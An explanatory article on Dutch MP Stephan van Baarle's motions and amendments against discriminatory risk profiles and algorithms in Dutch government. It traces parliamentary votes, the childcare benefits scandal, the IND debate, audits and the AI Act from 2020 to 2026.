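# Stephan van Baarle's motions against discriminatory algorithms in Dutch government

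## Who is Stephan van Baarle, and why did government algorithms become an issue in the Dutch parliament?

Stephan van Baarle is a Dutch politician who has sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of parliament, since 31 March 2021. On 3 August 2023 he succeeded Farid Azarkan as leader of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination and draws much of its support from voters with a Turkish or Moroccan background. Van Baarle has tabled or co-signed many proposals against discriminatory algorithms in Dutch government. Most are motions, which are statements or requests that the House adopts by majority vote. Motions put political pressure on the government but are not legally binding.

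DENK holds 3 of the 150 seats, the same number it won in 2017, 2021 and 2023. If every member votes, Van Baarle needs at least 73 votes from other parties to pass anything. Azarkan had faced the same problem in January 2021, two months before Van Baarle entered parliament, when the House debated the scandal that made algorithms a parliamentary issue.

### How a risk profile works

An agency that pays out benefits or grants cannot check everyone. It can follow up tips, draw names at random, or use a risk profile, a set of characteristics for picking people when there is no concrete suspicion against them. Amnesty International's explainer *Discriminerende risicoprofielen* (2022) describes how such a profile works. Its makers choose indicators, traits that they believe go together with a higher chance of breaking a rule, and give each one a value. A computer or an official combines the values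 into a score for each person, and the people with the highest scores get the extra check. A description of a suspect differs from a risk profile because the police already have a concrete suspicion, and the description may then include origin alongside build, clothing or a car.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a profile gives three points for a late form, two for a recent change of address and one for a foreign nationality, and that the agency checks everyone with six points or more. If two applicants have both recently moved and filed late, the Dutch applicant scores five and is not checked, while the foreign applicant scores six and gets a visit from an inspector. Nationality decides who is checked here even though it carries the least weight. Amnesty therefore rejects an argument it often hears, that nationality does little harm as one indicator among many heavier ones. It thinks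 the relevant comparison is between two people who differ only in origin, and it regards the higher score as a disadvantage even if no check follows.

This is direct distinction, because the profile contains the protected trait itself. Indirect distinction uses a trait that looks neutral but mainly affects one group. Amnesty gives the example of a municipality that scores welfare recipients on how well they speak Dutch and finds that recipients with a migration background get higher risk scores. The law leaves more room for indirect distinction, which an agency may defend if it has an objective justification. This requires a legitimate aim and suitable, necessary and proportionate means.

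A profile that uses postcodes can distinguish people by origin directly or indirectly. If postcode is included for an unrelated reason, and the high-scoring districts happen to house many people of one origin, the distinction is indirect. If the police add certain postcodes because people of that origin live there, Amnesty counts it as direct discrimination, with postcode standing in for origin. The data would look identical in both cases. Only the reason for using postcodes differs, and a citizen who receives a letter about a check has little chance of finding out that reason.

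The sharper dispute is over the use of nationality and ethnicity themselves. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021), Raymond Knops, then state secretary for the interior, gave the cabinet's view that public bodies may use indicators of origin only where an objective justification exists. Amnesty answers that no such justification can exist when an agency is looking for rule-breakers. It cites *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that nothing can justify a difference in treatment based solely or decisively on ethnic origin. Amnesty also rejects statistical justifications, since historical records often reflect existing inequality. It does not oppose all use of such data, however. It accepts that citizenship may matter when an agency decides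 whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and that an agency may use data on origin to test a profile for bias where the law allows it.

### Childcare benefits and student grants

The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and the benefits department of the tax authority used to run the scheme. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, officials there relied for years on computer models that assessed citizens automatically, and wrongly branded tens of thousands of people as fraudsters. In a debate on 23 April 2024, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, Luc Stultiens of the combined Green and Labour group described parents who had entered a child's date of birth incorrectly and then faced demands for far more than they could ever pay, while the tax authority lost documents that parents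 had sent in.

The department used nationality in its fraud checks. In the summer of 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) found that parts of the department's working method between 2014 and 2018 had been discriminatory and unlawful. Amnesty, using an invented country name, describes a case in which officials received a tip about 100 to 150 people of one nationality and then investigated all 6,047 applicants who held it. A parliamentary inquiry reached a similar conclusion in February 2024. *Voorstel van wet van de leden Bamenga en Koops*, a bill against ethnic profiling, quotes the inquiry's finding that the department had recorded nationality as a risk indicator without needing to, and that people without Dutch nationality had been treated unequally as a result.

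The same two members cite figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which counted 10,270 affected households in June 2022. In 7,260 of them, about 70 per cent, the victim was born abroad or had at least one parent born abroad. These figures alone cannot show how the victims were selected. They are based on birthplace, whereas the indicator was nationality, and many people with a parent from abroad are Dutch citizens. A fair test would also need the same breakdown for everyone who received the allowance. The findings of the AP and the inquiry are stronger evidence of discrimination because they concern what officials did with the data.

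The second case came to light after Van Baarle entered the House. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 it used an algorithm to select students who might be wrongly claiming the higher grant. Bamenga and Koops recount that in July 2023 it emerged that the algorithm disproportionately selected students with a migration background. The education minister halted it and commissioned an independent investigation. In the 2024 debate, Stultiens spoke of indirect discrimination at DUO, and of direct discrimination by level of education. Removing nationality from the profile would have dealt with a direct distinction in the childcare checks, but it would not prevent an indirect one like DUO's.

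### The motions of 2021 and the search through the ministries

Members had foreseen that second problem. In a debate on the childcare scandal on 19 January 2021, Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021) warned in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s* that deleting nationality would not remove the risk, since a profile could be built from birthplace, postcode or even an IP address. Jesse Klaver led GroenLinks, the Green party, and Azarkan signed for DENK. The motion asked the government to exclude nationality, ethnicity and birthplace completely from all risk models and blacklists, and to make sure that self-learning algorithms did not use them either. It also asked for a register describing which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and with which data, so that everyone could monitor them. The request did not include postcode, although the motion's reasoning had named it as a possible stand-in.

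The House voted a week later. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, the record of that day's votes, shows a broad majority for Klaver's motion, including the conservative-liberal VVD and the Christian democratic CDA. The House also adopted a motion by Lilian Marijnissen, leader of the Socialist Party, for a plan to clean up tainted data, risk models and the use of nationality throughout government. But it rejected a motion by Azarkan and the independent member Femke Merel van Kooten-Arissen to ban nationality and ethnicity from risk profiling in law enforcement. The VVD, the CDA and the smaller ChristenUnie, all in the governing coalition, backed Klaver's motion but opposed this ban. No party explained the difference during the vote. Azarkan was first signatory of eight motions that day. Five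 passed, including calls for a broad screening for discrimination and ethnic profiling and a legal framework for algorithms in the agencies that carry out policy.

The subject came up again four weeks after Van Baarle became a member, when the House met on 29 April 2021 over reports that the cabinet had withheld information about the scandal. In *Motie van de leden Klaver en Ploumen* (2021), Klaver and Labour Party leader Lilianne Ploumen proposed eight declarations. One was that racism must end as soon as possible, "in any case by stopping the use of discriminatory algorithms". The others dealt with matters such as legal aid, hardship clauses and parliament's right to information. Fourteen party groups, including DENK, VVD and CDA, voted in favour, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties bericht dat het kabinet informatie over de toeslagenaffaire*. The three opponents, which Computable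 named as PVV, Forum for Democracy and JA21, were all on the right.

The wording made that majority easy to reach. The motion makes no request to the government, does not define a discriminatory algorithm and does not mention a register, so parties that disagreed about when nationality may be used as an indicator could all condemn discrimination. The public Algorithm Register, which the government opened on 21 December 2022, came from Klaver's January motion.

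Knops announced the screening of the ministries on 8 April, three weeks before the Klaver and Ploumen vote. He told the Tweede Kamer that ending all use of risk models would do too much damage to supervision and enforcement, and that without using nationality the government could hardly serve diplomats or foreign students, or run immigration procedures at all. The cabinet therefore took Klaver's and Marijnissen's motions to cover only "unlawful or improper" use. Use was unlawful if legislation did not allow it, and improper if it had a legal basis but no objective justification. This meant reviewing risk models case by case instead of excluding them completely, as Klaver had requested. In answers to the Tweede Kamer that July, the cabinet repeated that it did not want to abolish risk models in advance.

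Knops planned the review in three steps. Each ministry would first look for indicators of origin by analysing its legislation, checking its registers of personal data processing and searching its own systems. It would then test whether each use was lawful and proper, and refer doubtful cases to the AP or the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. If a model failed the test, the ministry had to stop using it, correct or erase the data that came from it, and inform the people concerned.

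His successor, Alexandra van Huffelen, reported the outcome in February 2023 in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). The justice ministry had involved 61 organisations and stopped eleven uses of origin data, three of them in risk models. The interior ministry found such data in fifty processes but in no risk model. Infrastructure, Economic Affairs and Agriculture reported no unlawful or improper use. Foreign Affairs was still examining its handling of short-stay visas, and Defence had yet to report. A member had asked whether random selection might work about as well as risk models. Van Huffelen replied that a random sample could mean catching fewer offenders or hiring more staff, and that human selectors can be prejudiced too.

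These results deserve some caution because the ministries largely examined themselves. They set different limits on what they searched and did not report why. For example, in January 2023 the education ministry told the House that it considered all its uses of origin and gender lawful and proper, including those in one risk model. Six months later its minister halted DUO's algorithm. A search that starts from variables such as nationality and birthplace can easily miss a profile that singles out the same people through other variables.

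### What a member can do, and how the House votes

What happened to the January motions shows the weakness of parliamentary motions. A cabinet that ignores an adopted motion risks political conflict, but it can decide for itself how to interpret the text, and may do so narrowly.

An amendment changes the text of a bill or budget and becomes law if the amended bill passes, so a member needs a suitable bill to amend. Members can also write their own bill, called an initiative bill, but it has to go to the Council of State for advice and then through both chambers, and DENK has no seats in the Senate. Bamenga and Koops chose to write an initiative bill after an appeal court ruled in February 2023 that the border police may not select travellers by race. The cabinet held that the ruling applied only to those border checks. Bamenga and Koops's bill would amend the General Administrative Law Act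 (Awb) to prohibit all administrative bodies from making selection decisions based wholly or partly on race where equal treatment law forbids the distinction.

The House normally votes by party group. The chair reads out which groups are in favour and counts all their members as in favour, so the record shows how DENK or the VVD voted but not any doubts individual members had. Members can also vote one by one, as they did on another motion on 29 April 2021, for which the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen overige moties Bericht dat het kabinet informatie over de toeslagenaffaire* (2021) lists them by name.

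A motion can change between tabling and voting. Its sponsor may modify the text, often to win over hesitant parties, and the new version gets a new number. On 26 January 2021, for example, a motion on the failings of the administrative courts went from number 38 to number 47, but still lost. A sponsor may also hold a motion over, which postpones the vote without withdrawing the text. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Aanpak van discriminatie en racisme* (2022) records that a motion from a debate on 19 May 2022, on testing algorithms for discriminatory effects before public bodies start using them, was held over until 5 July, when the House adopted it.

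Ministers advise on a motion before the vote. If they advise against it, the governing parties have a reason to reject it, but the House can still adopt it. In January 2021 the House adopted a motion by Geert Wilders, leader of the PVV, to take over the private debts of the childcare victims, although the cabinet had advised against it. Wilders immediately asked for a letter within a week explaining how the cabinet would carry it out.

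## Did he seek a ban on nationality and ethnicity as selection criteria, and did parliament agree?

Van Baarle signed a motion for a full ban on nationality and ethnicity as selection criteria in October 2021, but the House did not vote on it with the others from that debate. Six months later, the House asked the government to investigate a narrower ban. Much of the disagreement since then has been about nationality. The VVD in particular wants to keep it available for some checks, even where no one defends using ethnicity.

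### The ban of October 2021

During the debate on the interior ministry's budget, Van Baarle co-signed a motion whose first signatory was Sylvana Simons, the only member for BIJ1, a left-wing anti-racist party. *Motie van de leden Simons en Van Baarle* (Simons and Van Baarle, 2021) called on the government to forbid ethnicity and nationality as risk factors in risk profiles. It named the police, the tax authority and the investigation services, and asked for special attention to digital tools for tracking citizens, such as discriminatory algorithms. Its only stated ground was that ethnic profiling violates Article 1 of the constitution, which prohibits discrimination. Seven weeks earlier, Simons alone had tabled almost the same text, without the tax authority, in *Motie van het lid Simons* (2021).

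DENK had tried something similar before Van Baarle entered parliament. In July 2020, *Motie van het lid Azarkan* (Azarkan, 2020) asked the government to declare risk profiles containing ethnicity discriminatory, make law enforcers stop using them, and take action against officials who drew them up. The 2021 motion by Simons and Van Baarle does not mention individual officials, but it is broader, covering nationality and the tax authority as well as ethnicity and law enforcement.

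Adding nationality probably made a majority harder to find. In November 2020 the ChristenUnie voted for a motion against algorithms that use ethnicity as a risk factor, but the House rejected it (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming motie Politie*, 2020). Two months later the party opposed Azarkan's proposed ban for law enforcement, which also covered nationality. A motion on ethnicity alone passed in 2021. In *Motie van het lid Belhaj c.s*, Belhaj, Simons and colleagues (2021) asked that public bodies stop using ethnicity to fight fraud. The ChristenUnie's Don Ceder signed it, but Van Baarle did not.

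Interior minister Kajsa Ollongren did not argue against the ban proposed in October, but she asked Simons to hold the motion over because the justice minister had promised a letter on the subject and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was preparing a legal framework for assessing risk profiles. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Begroting Binnenlandse Zaken 2022* (2021), Simons agreed but asked how long this would take, in case it was two and a half years. Her motion was not on the list in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Begroting Binnenlandse Zaken 2022* when the House voted on the other budget motions on 2 November. The Institute had finished its framework by April 2022, when members returned to the subject and tabled new texts.

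### What the House accepted in April 2022

The debate of 13 April 2022, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, produced four motions on risk profiles. Van Baarle signed one of them, and it never went to a vote.

Ceder said his party would not support a ban on all use of origin because risk profiling could sometimes be necessary or even beneficial, for example when it served to protect someone. He saw no such justification when law enforcers were looking for potential offenders. He and Songül Mutluer of the Labour Party therefore asked the cabinet to investigate an explicit ban on using nationality and ethnicity in that kind of profiling.

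Before the vote on 19 April, the two sponsors added a few words to the motion. The final version, which the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2022) prints in full, applies the phrase "without specific cause" to nationality. The ban would cover ethnicity in every case, but nationality only where an agency had no particular reason to consider it. The House adopted this version with the support of fourteen parties and independent members, including DENK, the VVD and the CDA. Only JA21, the PVV, Forum for Democracy and the Van Haga group voted against. Fifteen months earlier, the VVD, the CDA and the ChristenUnie had all rejected Azarkan's ban on the same kind of profiling. Their support now was not a complete reversal, since this motion called for an investigation and included the exception for nationality.

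The same three coalition parties, VVD, CDA and ChristenUnie, opposed suspending risk profiles in the meantime. Kwint and Leijten (2022), in *Motie van de leden Kwint en Leijten*, asked the government to stop using risk profiles on people who were not under specific suspicion, unless it had tested the profiles and ruled out disproportionate harm to the innocent. Peter Kwint of the Socialist Party said he had added the "unless" to make the request workable, because the House had already voted down a plain demand to stop. Interior minister Hanke Bruins Slot still advised against the motion, saying the ministries were busy reviewing their risk models and could not stop everything at once. DENK and D66, a progressive liberal party in the coalition, voted for it, but it failed, so untested profiles could stay in use during the review.

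Lisa Westerveld of GroenLinks objected to leaving the matter to case-by-case justification. She said the minister and all her officials had come up with only one example of justified ethnic distinction, and asked how a police officer on the street was supposed to apply the test every day. In her motion, she asked for concrete rules based on the Institute's framework. It passed with the same majority as Ceder's.

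The motion that Van Baarle did sign was more cautious than the ban he had proposed the previous autumn. In *Motie van het lid Mutluer c.s*, Mutluer, Ceder and Van Baarle (2022) wanted a new state commission on discrimination and racism to explore whether agencies could be allowed to use race or nationality in risk profiles only to protect or support people. They accepted that such distinctions can be objectively justified under strict conditions. Amnesty's position and the motion Van Baarle had signed with Simons both went considerably further.

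Bruins Slot took the motion over, meaning she promised to carry it out and the House did not need to vote. Salima Belhaj of D66 did not object, but she was uneasy. She said the state had used exactly this argument to defend border checks in a court case brought by Mpanzu Bamenga, claiming that officers had to be able to stop young women of certain nationalities because they might be victims of trafficking. Her example shows how hard it would be to enforce the limits of the exception. An officer who stops a woman to protect her may also be looking for the trafficker beside her, and the two stops feel the same to an innocent traveller.

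### An amendment on address checks

One day after that debate, Van Baarle tried to get a safeguard into law. The House was considering a bill to give municipalities central support in checking whether people live at their registered addresses. In a pilot before the bill, officials had used a profile that led them to investigate the addresses of older people born outside the Netherlands more often.

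The bill left some details to a later government decree. In *Amendement van het lid Van Baarle*, Van Baarle (2022) proposed that this decree must also set out how the government prevents any distinction that cannot be objectively justified under the Equal Treatment Act. He wanted the safeguards in binding rules because several non-discrimination guidelines already existed while the debate over what profiling may do continued.

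The amendment contains no ban on birthplace or any other criterion. Van Baarle's explanatory note expressly allows indirect distinction that has an objective justification, in line with the Equal Treatment Act, to which his clause refers. A flat ban would have had to override that act for one type of address check, and would have raised difficult questions about every trait that correlates with origin. Without a ban, the clause might not have stopped the pilot profile. Officials could have tried to defend birth abroad as a neutral-looking trait with an objective justification, though they would have had to state publicly how they guarded against discrimination. Klaver's motion of January 2021, by contrast, had called for birthplace to be removed from risk models completely.

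### The immigration service and the case for nationality

The argument over nationality was clearest in a debate on 15 September 2022, which DENK had requested, about the immigration and naturalisation service (IND). Only two other parties, the VVD and D66, took part. The Tweede Kamer's *Bericht dat de IND zich schuldig zou maken aan etnisch profileren* records the account given by Eric van der Burg, state secretary for justice. The IND had a risk model for companies with four indicators: size, sector, whether the company had a website and whether it had business premises. It also stored other data for possible later use. From 2011 these included the make-up of the company's board, which staff could enter as Dutch, Western, non-Western or a combination. In 2017 the IND's own lawyers warned that the method amounted to ethnic profiling and lacked a sound basis. The IND kept the model until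 2021.

Van der Burg said that the IND should never have recorded the information and should have stopped in 2017. But he denied that ethnic profiling had taken place, arguing that the board data had never been an indicator in the model. Van Baarle answered that staff could see the data in the IND's computer system and that decisions did not rest on the model alone. He asked whether the state secretary could rule out that an official had taken a director's origin into account. Van der Burg said he could not, because he did not know what went on in people's heads. For the same reason, he saw no point in an external investigation.

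That last step is weak, because an investigator could have compared how often the IND examined or turned down companies with different kinds of boards, and interviewed the staff who decided, as Van Baarle suggested. Van der Burg's argument about the definition was stronger. If ethnic profiling means selecting people by origin, recording their origin is not enough to qualify. Van Baarle thought it was enough, because officials had begun the record on the assumption that people from other countries were more likely to break the rules.

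Ruben Brekelmans of the VVD agreed that the IND had been wrong to keep such data, because it had no objective reason to. But he worried that the service would become afraid to use nationality at all. He challenged Van Baarle to describe an asylum application that could be assessed without it. He also mentioned work permits, which depend on whether someone comes from inside the EU, and countries such as Russia, China and Iran that spy on the Netherlands.

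Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 replied that nationality obviously matters in deciding an asylum claim, but should never play a part in a risk profile, which tries to predict who will commit fraud. If officials had concrete information about, say, a smuggling network, she argued, they had a reason to act and did not need an algorithm's forecast.

Her distinction answers most of Brekelmans's examples, but it does not settle one of them. If the government knows that Iran, Russia and China are after particular scientific knowledge, Brekelmans did not find it strange for officials to look harder at an Iranian applying for a student visa in a sensitive field than at an Australian. This is a risk profile, because the concrete reason for concern is about the country rather than the student, and nationality decides who gets the closer look. The test of objective justification is meant to decide whether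 the aim is important enough and whether another method would do. The IND's use of board data could not have passed that test on these grounds. Van der Burg confirmed that the service had recorded broad categories rather than countries, so it could not have picked out a Russian or Iranian director.

Van Baarle did not address the asylum question or the student visa. He accused the VVD of spending most of its speech protecting the IND's freedom to use nationality instead of asking about the people and companies on record, and said that attitudes like this had caused the childcare benefits scandal. Brekelmans objected to the word racism because the IND had not recorded skin colour, and answered that if nobody had used the data, there were no victims. This did not answer Van Baarle's strongest argument, because the investigation he wanted was the way to find out whether there were any.

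Van Baarle tabled two motions. In *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2022), he asked the House to disapprove of the IND's ethnic profiling. In the other, he asked for an independent external investigation into the effects of the records, how the policy had come about and who had received the data. Before the vote, he narrowed the investigation to whether the records had influenced decisions, with the results to go to the House and the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy. The revised motion still stated that the IND had kept a blacklist of directors' countries of birth, although Van der Burg had confirmed in the debate that it had not recorded countries or kept a list.

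The House rejected both motions on 27 September. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de IND zich schuldig zou maken aan etnisch* (2022) shows that only a handful of small parties and independents supported the motion of disapproval, among them the Socialist Party, BIJ1 and the farmers' party BBB. D66 and the VVD voted against it, although Dekker-Abdulaziz had spoken of a government that "literally" profiles by ethnicity and Brekelmans had called the records ethnic profiling. The motion for an investigation came closer to passing because D66, GroenLinks, Labour and Volt also backed it, but it failed without the VVD, the CDA or the ChristenUnie. Van der Burg did promise that, before the IND introduced any new risk model, he would tell the House which indicators it planned to use.

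### After the parliamentary inquiry

Van Baarle had more success after an inquiry had established the facts. In April 2024 the House debated the inquiry's report on fraud policy, which found that the authorities had violated the right to equal treatment. In *Motie van het lid Van Baarle*, Van Baarle (2024) asked members to endorse that conclusion and the government to say what further measures it would take to prevent such violations. The motion passed with support from the VVD, the CDA, the ChristenUnie and even JA21.

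The PVV, BBB and Forum for Democracy voted against Van Baarle's motion. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024) shows that BBB and Forum had just voted for a motion endorsing the whole report, including the finding on equal treatment. They gave no reason for the difference, but they may have objected to the request for further measures or to Van Baarle's singling out of discrimination. His motion concerned what had gone wrong in the past and did not specify which criteria agencies must stop using.

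In January 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a new framework for assessing risk profiles. That March, Bamenga, by then a D66 MP, introduced a motion asking the government to apply the framework in full at every public body that uses risk profiles. Van Baarle was one of four co-signatories. His own motions in the same debate were about hatred of Muslims and young Muslims' trust in politics.

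Interior minister Judith Uitermark agreed only to try to carry out Bamenga's request. In the debate of 19 March 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, she said she had no authority over other ministries. Ceder, who had also signed the motion, asked whether "all public bodies" included the foreign ministry, whose profile for visa applicants Amnesty had called discriminatory. Uitermark first said that a ministry was not a public body in this sense, then promised to make the same effort with the foreign minister. Bamenga accepted her reading in return for a promise to keep the House informed. The motion passed on 25 March without the VVD's support. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2025), the party supported two related motions on testing public services for discrimination, so it did not oppose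 checks in general.

In the same debate, Uitermark said the state commission was now studying whether race and nationality should be used only to protect or support people, a question raised almost three years earlier in the motion Van Baarle signed in 2022. The commission's eventual advice on profiling was stricter than anything the House had adopted. According to a summary by Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party in June 2026, the commission advised the government to halt its current data-driven profiling and limit new uses until it can guarantee that the systems are fair and respect human rights.

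Beckerman asked the government to carry out that advice. In the debate of 10 June, interior minister Pieter Heerma called her motion premature because the cabinet had not yet responded to the commission's reports (Tweede Kamer, *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*). The House rejected it six days later. DENK and five other parties voted in favour, but D66 did not (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, 2026). Van Baarle tabled six motions of his own in the debate, none of which dealt with origin as a selection criterion.

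### Border checks and a bill by other members

The courts went further than parliament on ethnicity. Bamenga and several human rights organisations had sued the state over checks in which the border police, the Koninklijke Marechaussee, select travellers for questioning. They lost before the district court in September 2021. Soon afterwards the border police decided to stop using ethnicity as an indicator, and in November Simons and Koekkoek (2021) asked the government to make the police, the tax authority, the benefits agency UWV and the municipalities do the same. Bamenga won his appeal in The Hague in February 2023. The court held that race may not be a reason for selecting a traveller, even alongside other reasons.

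The cabinet applied the judgment only to those border checks, so nothing changed for tax inspectors or municipal welfare departments. The judgment also leaves the argument about nationality partly open, because it concerned race. At a border, though, race and nationality are hard to separate. An officer sees a traveller's face before seeing a passport, so a profile meant to find certain nationalities can easily become selection by skin colour. An official assessing a visa application does not have that problem, and the VVD's case for using nationality is strongest there.

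The initiative bill by Bamenga and Willem Koops, a member for the centrist party NSC, would extend the rule beyond the border. Van Baarle is not a sponsor. The bill defines ethnic profiling broadly, counting nationality, language and religion among the traits of origin that can make a selection discriminatory. But because it relies on existing equal treatment law, that law's exceptions would still apply, and the student visa would still have to be argued case by case. The cabinet could no longer answer that the Hague judgment applies only at the border. The bill went to the Council of State for advice in 2025. NSC lost all its seats in the election that October, leaving Bamenga as the only sponsor still in the House.

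## What checks and safeguards did he demand, and was the AI Act an answer?

Besides a ban on using nationality in risk profiles, Van Baarle made proposals from October 2021 on how public bodies should test their algorithms, who should check those tests, and whether the law should require any of this. The House tended to support his requests for the government to study or publicise something, but tended to reject his calls for outside checks and binding rules. The main exception came in July 2022, when the House asked for a law against discrimination by algorithms. The government wrote no bill, and in April 2024 it told the House that the AI Act, the European Union's new regulation on artificial intelligence, had met the request.

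### Outside checks

Van Baarle, Den Haan and Simons (2021), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, asked the government to have algorithms, including its own, checked for discrimination, arbitrariness and enough transparency to allow supervision. They wanted existing regulators, rather than a new one, to have a stronger watchdog role, so that somebody stepped in when an algorithm violated people's rights. The motion failed on 2 November 2021, with all four governing parties (VVD, D66, CDA and ChristenUnie) voting against it, according to the Tweede Kamer. Less than two years later, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties listed an algorithm supervisor among the government's own measures.

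In March 2022 the ministries were searching for discriminatory risk models, largely by investigating themselves. Van Baarle, Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party asked for an external check on the results (Van Baarle, Kathmann and Leijten (2022), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*). D66 and the ChristenUnie supported him this time, but the VVD and the CDA did not, and the motion narrowly failed (Tweede Kamer (2022), in *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit*).

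The government arranged an audit even though the House had rejected Van Baarle's motion. In December 2024 Zsolt Szabó, then state secretary for the interior, sent the House the findings of central government's audit service. His letter cited the motion as the reason for the audit but did not mention its rejection. He reported that the ministries had taken steps to make their search accurate and complete, and had visibly tested whether each use of origin data was lawful. The ministries used different methods to test for improper use, meaning use without an objective justification.

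Szabó saw no problem in this, because the government had deliberately let each ministry choose an approach that suited it. But most of the dispute over discrimination is about justification, and two ministries using different tests could reach opposite verdicts on the same indicator. The audit was also narrower than the check Van Baarle had wanted, because the auditors examined how the ministries had organised the search, while his motion concerned the results.

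That June, Bouchallikh, Van Baarle and Van Raan (2022) went further in *Motie van het lid Bouchallikh c.s*, calling for a thorough, independent investigation into whether national or local government still used any discriminatory algorithms. They cited journalists' reports that municipalities still used predictive models built on historical data about demographic groups, and they named postcode and income as possible proxies for protected traits.

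The Socialist Party agreed with every part of this reasoning but voted against the motion. Leijten explained that the ministries were already investigating and cleaning up, so the House did not need to ask again. The motion would have failed even with her party's votes, because all four governing parties also opposed it. Her explanation was too optimistic, because the ministries' search did not cover municipalities, where the journalists had found the predictive models.

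### The design guide and the human rights assessment

Public bodies that wanted to prevent discrimination could already use two voluntary tools. Researchers at Tilburg University had written a guide to "non-discrimination by design", published in 2021, which translates equal treatment law into questions for the people who build an algorithm. Utrecht University had developed the IAMA, a human rights impact assessment that an organisation can work through before building an algorithm.

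The House readily supported proposals to promote the guide. Van Baarle (2021), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, asked the government to check, a year after distributing the guide, how many national and local bodies knew of it and followed its recommendations. The four governing parties voted for this on the same day they rejected stronger supervision. In April 2022 they also backed a request by Van Baarle, Kathmann and Leijten (2022), in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s*, to spread the guide among private parties that might process data related to people's origin.

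In July 2023, Van Huffelen responded to the first motion for the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, reporting that 73 per cent of the ministries knew the guide. A little over half of those had looked at its contents. Only 8 per cent had applied it, in part or on one occasion. The survey went to ministries and the agencies that carry out their policies, which left Van Baarle's question about local authorities unanswered.

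Government auditors also held eight interviews. Interviewees found the guide clear about risks and possible measures but not about who was supposed to do what, and they wanted a single framework instead of several documents. Van Huffelen promised to include the guide's norms in such a framework and to develop voluntary training. She also announced a campaign for private parties, but defined these as companies that build algorithms for the government. The motion had covered any private party that might handle data on origin, which could include a bank or an insurer with no government contract. In February 2025, Doğukan Ergin, who sits in the House for DENK, was still asking how far private parties followed the guide (Ergin, 2025, *Motie van het lid Ergin*).

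In October 2022, Van Baarle proposed amending the interior ministry's budget to set aside €250,000 for a pilot in which advisers would help municipalities apply the IAMA and the design guide before and during the development of an algorithm. Those municipalities could then serve as models for others. The money would come from unallocated funds in the same budget article, so total spending would not change.

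A municipal trial followed, although Van Huffelen attributed it to a separate motion by Van Baarle that asked her to select municipalities for it. By July 2023 her ministry had been in contact with twelve municipalities and two provinces. Eight assessments had started and four were pending, with support from Utrecht University and a team of government IT specialists. Two municipalities declined because they saw no suitable case of their own.

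In the trial, Enschede assessed a fraud detection system and Den Bosch assessed cameras that recognise violence. Other cases included noise measurement and port registration, where ethnic discrimination seems a much smaller risk. Participation was voluntary, so the trial could show whether the IAMA was workable, but it was unlikely to reveal problems in municipalities that preferred not to examine their algorithms.

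In April 2022 the House had asked for more than a trial, adopting a motion by Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks and Dekker-Abdulaziz for compulsory impact assessments before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Even the VVD voted in favour. Van Huffelen preferred to wait for the AI Act, which she expected to require an analysis of human rights risks. After a further motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz, she promised in July 2023 that all new high-risk algorithms would undergo an IAMA. Amnesty International noted in *Rondetafelgesprek risicoprofilering in het handhavingsbeleid*, a May 2024 paper for a parliamentary round table, that the assessment was still not a legal requirement.

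### The law the House asked for

The most ambitious of these proposals is a one-sentence request in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (Van Baarle, Leijten and colleagues, 2022). It asked the government to send the House a bill as soon as possible that would oblige public bodies and companies to use concrete safeguards against discrimination when developing and deploying algorithms. The other signatories were Bouchallikh and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The motion does not specify the safeguards.

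The House adopted it on 5 July 2022, the day it rejected the independent search. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Hoofdlijnendebat Digitale zaken*, D66, the ChristenUnie and the CDA joined the left-wing parties, BBB and several independents in voting for it. Three months earlier, the CDA had opposed an outside check on the ministries. The VVD, the SGP (a conservative Protestant party), JA21, the PVV, Forum for Democracy and the Van Haga group voted against.

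In March 2023 Van Baarle and Kathmann tried to get safeguards into the rules that the government was preparing for the AI Act. In *Motie van de leden Van Baarle en Kathmann* (2023), they argued that the Netherlands was free to choose how it would test algorithms. They asked for compulsory, concrete safeguards for public and private organisations, covering development, use and evaluation. The House had requested a bill with much the same safeguards nine months before. D66 voted in favour again, but the CDA and the ChristenUnie had changed sides, and the motion failed.

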